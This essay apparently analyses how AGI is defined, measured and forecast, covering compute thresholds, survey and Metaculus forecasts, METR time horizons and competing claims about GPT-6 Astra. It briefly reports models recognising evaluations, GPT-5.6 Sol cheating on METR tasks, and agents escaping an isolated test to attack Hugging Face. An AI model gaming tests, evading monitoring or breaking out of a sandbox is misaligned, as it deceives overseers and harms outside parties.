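Someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98% of the population. OpenAI compares log-perplexity with IQ, but a log-perplexity of 0.76 doesn't show how a system compares with people, which OpenAI's proposed limits require.

One could compare models with people by asking people to predict tokens too. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues did this in 2022, in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, and found that people did worse than even one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, a model that couldn't do most people's jobs. Models passed people at this task long before anyone seriously claimed that AGI had arrived, so the gap between a model's score and a person's can't show whether the model is superintelligent.

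Developers could instead record which abilities appear at each score and compare them with people's abilities. The proposal needs something like this, but developers can do it only after the abilities have appeared. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. A developer who stops at 0.70 may therefore stop well before or well after the point at which people lose control.

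Monitorability comes closer to measuring the gap between a system and people. Evaluators could train a model to misbehave in known ways and measure what share of cases human monitors catch using their tools. If that share fell from 95% to 60% between one model and the next, people would have become less able to detect misbehaviour, which matters for safety whatever the model's IQ. Pachocki expects models in the next window to be better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make such results less trustworthy. Developers could still use perplexity to decide when to repeat the tests.

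### Limits on computing power

Regulators can avoid defining superintelligence by setting thresholds for the resources used to build a model. In 2023 OpenAI suggested international inspections for any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power, and thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make this feasible. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2025 California law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations.

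For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. This calculation doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. The developer can do it before training starts, and inspectors can compare the result with the number of chips in a data centre and the electricity they use.

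The drawback of a fixed limit on computing power is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, after three years the limit allows models that would once have needed eight times as much. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, whose personal comments appear in thezvi, prefers perplexity to computing power alone because a better training method lowers perplexity even when the number of operations stays the same.

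Neither kind of limit would restrict the company with the million engineers. A model's perplexity and the computing power used to train it stay the same no matter how many copies are running or how fast. Only a limit on the chips available to run models would restrict how many copies a company can use and how fast they run. That limit would have to cover commercial use as well as research, because chips that serve millions of customers during the day could run a million engineers at night.

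## What does an unclear definition do to forecasts?

A forecast of AGI needs a definition of AGI, unlike a limit on computing power. "AGI by 2030" means little until the forecaster specifies what has to exist by then. Published dates run from the next few years to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people who had published in leading venues answered. Some predicted "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others predicted "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply.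 Both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether anyone adopts them, and both ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

The two sound nearly equivalent. A dentist's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do the dentist's job, and everyone else's. But the researchers put a 50% chance on the first milestone by 2047 and on the second only by 2116. The other rounds had similar gaps:

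| Survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The researchers still don't know why the gap is so large, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 1,580 respondents answered before GPT-5 existed, and they probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

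Grace and colleagues suggest that the questions around each definition may have affected the answers. Only people given the version about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People given the version about occupations were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date.

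Respondents may also doubt that a job is only a list of tasks. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every worker handles a hundred such things a day that nobody would build a training programme for. A researcher who pictures "every task" as a list of well-described assignments could, without contradiction, expect "every occupation" to take longer to automate.

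Even with the definition unchanged, the form of the question made a large difference. Respondents who were asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave answers that came to 17 years from the survey, while those asked for the probability for certain years gave answers that came to 34. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning such answers into one date takes further judgement, because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few numbers and then combine the curves. A survey date such as 2047 could easily have been a decade earlier or later with the same researchers.

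### What has to happen on Metaculus

Forecasting sites try to avoid this with resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question is settled. On Metaculus, which scores forecasts made by the public, two questions about AGI have each attracted more than 1,700 forecasters. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily.

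The first condition is to pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest last held in 2019, so no current model can enter it. The site's administrators have interpreted the standard as a test by reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. The second condition is a score of 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy.

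Third, the system must read images of the pages of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section. One version of the question also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can't check for a commercial model. Finally, the system must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

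Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, claimed in February 2026 that the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, was the only requirement AI had yet to meet, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single model to do everything. A current model could probably pass both the Winograd and SAT tests, but whether it would pass the Turing test depends on how strict the judges are. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the Atari game may be achievable too, though it also demands quick reactions.

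The harder question, about the "first general" AI system, also has four conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces:

| Condition | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to unmask it | Needs an organiser and skilled judges |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | Needs a capable robot and someone willing to stage the demonstration |
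| Average at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions from many fields | Met by leading models |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but few people still use the test |

The system must also be "unified", so it can, for example, name the parts of the car while building it. This rules out four specialised programs behind one menu. The conditions have also changed. Manifold's copy still requires 75% in every subject of the multiple-choice test, whereas the wording preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* in March 2026 sets a minimum only for the average score.

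Forecasting questions that rely on old benchmarks can go unresolved. A 2022 Metaculus question asked how well the best models would do on the easier exercises in APPS, a coding benchmark. It closed in September 2025 but still had no official answer in June 2026, when models were already writing most of the code at some AI companies.

The harder question can be settled by a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he chooses. The last two routes don't require the model car test, but they bring back some of the discretion that the detailed conditions were supposed to remove.

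### Dates that keep moving

In early 2020, forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2050. By 2023 the median had fallen to January 2026, according to The Decoder. That date has passed. Later copies of the site, including Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, give these medians:

| When forecasters gave the median | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
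|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From December 2024 to June 2026, the median forecast for the easier milestone stayed two years away. Models improved greatly in those eighteen months, so forecasters probably hadn't become more pessimistic about AI in general. They may have noticed that a company has little reason to train its best model on a 1984 video game or to recreate a defunct contest. Both medians then fell sharply between June and October, a period that included Astra's release.

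Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median in October 2026 was 28. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add up, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But the order would make sense if forecasters expect AI to outthink people before a machine can assemble the model Ferrari that the general AI question requires.

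The forecasts are more useful to someone who knows their conditions. The model car condition matters to a reader interested in robots, but one who wants to know when AI could replace office workers needs a different forecast.

### The best professionals or a typical person?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks a question closer to the second concern. The question requires a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and running it can cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

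The definition sets a date, a price and a comparison group, but nobody is going to test a system in every occupation. The Institute instead asks when more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. Forecasters must therefore predict both the technology and their colleagues' opinion of it. A footnote to the same post describes the milestone as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

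In spring 2026, the median expert put the chance of such an agreement before 2100 at 80%. If it happens by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. Newspapers could easily report that experts expect AGI by 2050, but the condition matters:

chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

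chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

So the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving falls between the two, in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, uses a much lower standard. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In late 2025 he put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. His forecast is compatible with the Institute's, since a machine might match a typical person decades before it beats nine out of ten tax lawyers, radiologists and translators at their own work.

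Anthropic's forecast is bolder than either. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this a prediction of AGI and tries to make it testable, which is sensible now that the date is so close. But calling both "AGI" makes a forecast of a Nobel-level machine in 2027 look nearly the same as a forecast of a machine with a typical person's abilities in 2028.

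### Disagreement about words, disagreement about the world

Two forecasters who give different dates may be disagreeing only about what a word means, in which case their dates will converge once they adopt the same definition. If the dates still differ, at least part of the disagreement is about what will happen.

Forecasts from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute give a rough test of how much definitions affect dates. AI Impacts' task-based definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The Institute's definition leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost five times as much as people. It is stricter about whom the machine must beat but easier to meet in most other respects, yet the Institute's median date is 2050, against 2042 for AI Impacts. The definitions alone don't explain this well.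 The two groups probably expect different rates of progress, and they produced their dates by different methods.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* puts fifteen forecasts, most of them by well-known researchers, on one chart. The forecasts still vary widely, so a good deal of the disagreement is about what will happen rather than what the terms mean. The comparison is inexact, though, because the title refers to "all" cognitive labour and the chart to "most" of it, and one forecast comes from Metaculus.

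Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The post separately estimates a "diffusion gap", the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs, and gives it an even chance of lasting less than ten years. Customers, regulators and training for particular workplaces could all slow adoption, as they did with personal computers.

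Dwarkesh Podcast defines AGI as AI that can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which Patel expects within a decade or two. He calls the supposed lag in adoption "cope for missing capabilities", because companies hire skilled immigrants without waiting decades, and an AI worker that could read all of a firm's files in minutes would be even easier to take on. He concludes that if companies aren't replacing their staff with AI, the AI isn't good enough yet. Agreeing on 90% or 95% wouldn't settle whether adoption lags behind capability. It would help to see whether firms that get a clearly capable system adopt it quickly or run into the obstacles that Astral Codex Ten describes.

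Patel also defends sometimes changing the definition. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that work requires more than he had realised. It's reasonable to learn from a failed prediction, but the forecast should still be scored under its original definition. Otherwise, a forecaster could avoid ever being wrong by revising the definition after every surprise.

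People given the same definition of AGI can still disagree about whether it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said it already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it was impossible. They could all try the same models, so some of them must have interpreted "a wide range" and "well-trained" differently.

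### How long a task can a model finish?

Forecasters can avoid the word AGI altogether and predict something narrower. The best-known candidate is the time horizon published by METR, the evaluation group. METR gives models software tasks that it has also timed skilled people on, and fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 16 hours and β = 1, a model has a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task, so its "80% horizon" is 4 hours.

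This gives forecasters a number to predict, and they soon had a result to check their predictions against. In the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028.

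The implications of such a number are less clear. METR (2025) acknowledged significant disagreement about how to interpret measurements of research ability. A forecaster who wants to know when models will finish a month of work, about 167 hours, has to project a 54-fold increase from 3.1 hours, or nearly six doublings. That would take about two years at one doubling every four months, a common recent estimate, or more than three years at one every seven months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025. The forecaster also has to assume that tidy test tasks represent messy real ones.

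METR also considers its measure unreliable above 16 hours, because it has too few tasks of that length. Cheating became a bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's estimate was about 11 hours under one way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated, and more than 270 hours under another. That is a factor of about 25, or between four and five doublings, so the scoring rule made as much difference as a year and a half of progress. An employer would count a cheated task as a failure, because the work didn't get done. But someone assessing the model's dangers would want to know whether it could have done the task honestly, and the failure doesn't show that it couldn't.

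### Automating the people who build AI

Other milestones concern AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could make everything else happen sooner. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses the "automated coder", a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. This definition specifies the work, where it is done and whom the system could replace, and it doesn't require robotics, passing a Turing test or expertise in tax law. Forecasters would still have to judge whether a system could replace the staff, which may never actually happen, since a company can keep its programmers long after it could manage without them.

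Even if a model writes most of a company's code, that doesn't necessarily mean it has automated the company's AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic may still need people as much as ever if they decide what to build and catch the few errors that would ruin a training run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that some staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

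Forecasters often confuse the automated coder milestone with AGI. In September 2026, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog took the Metaculus median, then February 2033, as the latest likely date for AGI, "presumably including a supercoder". The Metaculus question doesn't require a supercoder, but it does require a system that can assemble a car, which an automated coder wouldn't have to do.

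Anthropic's measure grades research work on six levels, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). A scale like this can show gradual change, which a single threshold can't, but the result depends heavily on the level quoted. Over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, where "AI collaborates". The share at AL4, where Claude leads under human supervision, was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't repeat them without access to the company's internal work.

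OpenAI instead counts effort. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every day of human work in November 2026. Measuring effort is easier than deciding who led a project, but it doesn't show how much the agents achieved. OpenAI could double the figure by having its agents run experiments that no researcher would have thought worth the time.

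## Has AGI already arrived, and would it matter?

Some of the people who build and sell AI now say that AGI has arrived, after years of predicting it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia had both said that AGI was here.

### What the executives said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He expected AGI within a couple of years, still uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. By September he thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The New Stack's account of the press briefing for Astra, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the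 term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* for replacing the undefined word "intelligent" with a test. He doesn't seem to have done the same for AGI. The AGI Society quotes him as saying in that interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and found no definition or threshold behind the remark. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", which isn't a test either.

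Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made at least three different claims about whether AGI has arrived. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Kahn's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reports that Huang answered "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that the company wouldn't have to keep its value. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reports that he told investors in August that AGI had arrived "for many tasks". On 6 September he wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived".

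Huang's company had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had supplied the chips that trained Astra, and his post promised 400,000 more. According to Fortune (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, though he could still be right. A more serious problem is that he gave no test for AGI, so nobody can check his claim. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's official account announced Astra's benchmark results without using the word AGI.

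Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But in August he forecast that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Only Altman can settle that forecast, because it depends on what he would call AGI. On 1 December he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, but Business Standard's account, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), mentions no declaration of AGI.

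### What Astra's tests cover

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which promotes research on general AI, compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. Astra did best at learning unfamiliar games, nearly saturating ARC-AGI-3 on the more favourable harness. The other scores, which come from OpenAI, are uneven. Astra got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Brockman had told reporters that computer use was a particularly important part of what Astra could do.

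For some famous tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison relies on earlier models. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an imitation game experiment in which people talked to GPT-4.5 and to another person for five minutes each, then guessed which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Astra is probably at least as capable as its predecessors, but that is an inference rather than a test result.

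Other tests on the list require a body. Scientific American describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, it must take a university degree alongside human students. Astra can't attempt the coffee test without a robot, so a failure would be partly due to the robot, and someone who counts only cognitive tasks can reasonably ignore the result. Computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test is harder to dismiss because it measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for, many of which need no body.

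The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for moving fluids. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped check it by translating it into formal language. Even if GPT-4.5 passes for human, Astra masters new games and a third model solves a great mathematical problem, OpenAI hasn't yet shown one system that does all three.

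### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus answered Huang's post by pointing to criteria he had helped write almost two years earlier. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks. Brundage was much more optimistic about AI than Marcus, but they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

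| Human level, roughly | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging, accurate obituaries and short biographies; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
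| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality discovery; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. On money alone, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks the chance of success is above about 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). A panel of judges will decide the result. Developers may adapt a system to a task, using about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they can't enter ten separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

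Astra's record is relevant to at least two of the tasks. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it may be able to learn new video games, though commercial games are far more varied than small grid puzzles. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof relates to the mathematics task, but the suggested test for that task uses 20 papers from different fields, and a system would have to succeed on all of them.

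The pass mark of eight is very demanding. A system that did everything except write great books, write great screenplays and make great discoveries would score seven and fail. Hardly any person could score eight, so failure wouldn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence in the ordinary human sense. Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

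### Did AGI arrive before Astra?

Some researchers think AGI had already arrived by 2023. That year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for many kinds of calculation, so historians regard it as an early general-purpose computer. They argued that language models were general in a similar way, because the models could discuss almost any topic and attempt tasks that nobody had trained them for. In their view, later work would improve models that were already general.

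In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist, provided that people compare fairly and don't judge everything by its likeness to humans. A test that required a machine to be universal and infallible would be unfair because every human would also fail it.

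Critics reply that the machines lack abilities that even average people have, most clearly the ability to learn on the job. In 2025, AI Snake Oil noted that even a much better version of OpenAI's o3 couldn't acquire new skills from experience unless its developers updated its training. A defender of the Nature comment could answer that a person who can no longer form new memories is still intelligent. That is true, but such a person would struggle to hold down a job, so the critics' objection is stronger against definitions of AGI that concern work.

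Reliability is a similar issue. Marcus complains in R&D World that language models "do stupid things all the time", such as drawing five hands when a user asks for three. His examples predate Astra, but even rare mistakes add up over a long project. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its errors, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). People make mistakes too, but they often catch them, and colleagues learn which kinds to expect.

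Other critics doubt that a model trained on human writing can have original ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof would be strong evidence against them if it holds up, although it would support the case for OpenAI's internal model more than the case for Astra. Not having produced such a proof would be an odd reason to deny earlier models the AGI label, since most people never have an idea that good.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, Benjamin Todd considers defining AGI as AI that an employer would rather hire than a person for almost any job. He thinks AI clearly hadn't met that definition. Some people respond that the "raw" intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that building the software is a large part of the challenge anyway, so if nobody has built it, the AGI doesn't exist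 yet.

### One model, many verdicts

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from a consultancy, agrees with Huang but sets a low bar. Its first stage, "competent" AGI, has to work effectively in one field under close supervision. Under OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, a system that needs close supervision doesn't qualify, because AGI has to be "highly autonomous". Applied to what is publicly known about Astra, the definitions give these results:

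| What the definition requires | Is Astra an AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability with language and new tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | The models of 2023 already qualified |
| "Emerging" level (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 |
| Competence in one field under supervision (Forrester) | Yes | The first of its four stages |
| At least the median skilled adult on most tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Undecided | Nobody has fixed the list of tasks |
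| 100% across ten abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | Not shown | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing memories |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not shown | The evidence covers one family of games |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown | Good results on packaged office tasks, but no proof of autonomy across most jobs |
| Being the preferred hire for almost any job (Todd) | Almost certainly not | The best model in the July update of the Remote Labor Index failed at most freelance projects |

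The facts about Astra are the same in every row. Better testing could settle some of the cases marked "not shown", but it wouldn't bring Todd's definition and Forrester's into agreement.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, but it would do little to weaken Agüera y Arcas's view. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. But the lack of a definition is a reason to withhold judgment, since on Majumdar's view it would make Huang's claim undefined rather than false.

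### What could anyone do with the news?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025, well before Astra, that a declaration of AGI would not matter whichever definition a company used. In AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, no particular level of ability has special significance, and the economic effects depend on how quickly people adopt the technology.

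They conclude that the news is "not actionable". A hospital manager who read Huang's post still had to find out how often Astra misreads a scan and who is responsible when it does. A European regulator still had to apply a threshold based on computing power. A safety team needed to know whether the model could break into computers or recognise that it was being watched, and neither can be inferred from the word AGI.

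The one important exception in 2025 was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had a clause under which declaring AGI could move billions of dollars. The companies had dropped the clause by the time Astra launched, so it cost no one any money when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

A published test result gives more information about a model than a company's declaration of AGI does, and it is easier to check. A declaration may still be useful evidence, since company leaders see systems that outsiders can't. But Narayanan and Kapoor warned that companies would have enormous incentives to call something AGI, which makes a declaration hard to interpret.

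Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is less convincing. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings allow it to do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two in his description of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments requires permission. They think people can keep withholding such permission however capable AI becomes, and conclude that no level of capability makes losing control inevitable.

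But a capable system may be able to get power that nobody meant to give it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. How secure a test environment must be depends on how good the system is at escaping, so safety teams need capability thresholds, even if Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the fault lay in the environment OpenAI built. The thresholds need to cover specific skills such as hacking, and a general label like "AGI" is a poor substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of AI that rapidly improves itself, and they note that a system could be an AGI without being close to that point, or close to that point without being an AGI.

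### Should researchers still aim for it?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is also a poor goal for research. They say that sharing the term hides researchers' disagreements about what they are trying to build. They also say it encourages bad science, because when the target is undefined, no experiment can clearly show a lack of progress towards it. And it lets developers put off hard decisions about whom a system is for and what it should do well, by assuming that a sufficiently general system will serve everyone.

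They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue several at once, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing them. A hospital might want a model that detects a certain cancer earlier, for example, and doctors and patients could help decide which errors matter most. Marcus similarly suggests in R&D World that AGI may not be the right goal for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of biological molecules.

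The past decade partly supports the other side. OpenAI has pursued AGI since 2015, and its general-purpose language models proved useful for translation, programming and many other jobs that once required separate systems. A committee that funded only well-specified projects might not have funded them. Specific goals can also lead to bad science, since developers can train a model to do well on a narrow test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that AGI shouldn't be the goal of the whole field, but their argument gives much less reason to stop any single laboratory from pursuing generality.

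### A good direction, a poor address

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination for a drive. A driver leaving New York doesn't need a street address, because the first few thousand kilometres are the same wherever in the Bay Area she is going. Once she gets close, she needs a more specific destination, since San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose are all in the area.

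When AI was still narrow, the vague term "AGI" helped people think ahead. DeepMind's founders put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of their first business plan in 2010, according to Kahn. Brockman told Stratechery that before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he ran a weekly reading group on AI safety, which was then mostly philosophy. If these people had waited for an exact definition, they would have started worrying about general systems much later.

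Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when the cloud was far away, but today's systems are inside it, so they satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in a way earlier AI wasn't.

The vagueness of the term "AGI" helped make warnings about it possible, but can now undermine them. People who have heard for years that AGI might transform or destroy civilisation could look at Astra, see that daily life goes on, and decide that the warnings were exaggerated. Siegler joked that AGI was here and his computer still couldn't arrange his mother's trip home from the airport.

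Toner recommends that anyone predicting a great change name the development that would cause it. If the concern is an explosion in AI progress, the milestone is fully automated AI research. If it is permanent mass unemployment, the milestone is AI as adaptable as people. Someone worried that AI might get rid of humans once it no longer needed them should watch for AI that can maintain its own supply of energy and chips. If AI became conscious, that would change how people ought to treat it, whatever work it could do. A single system could reach one of these milestones years before another.

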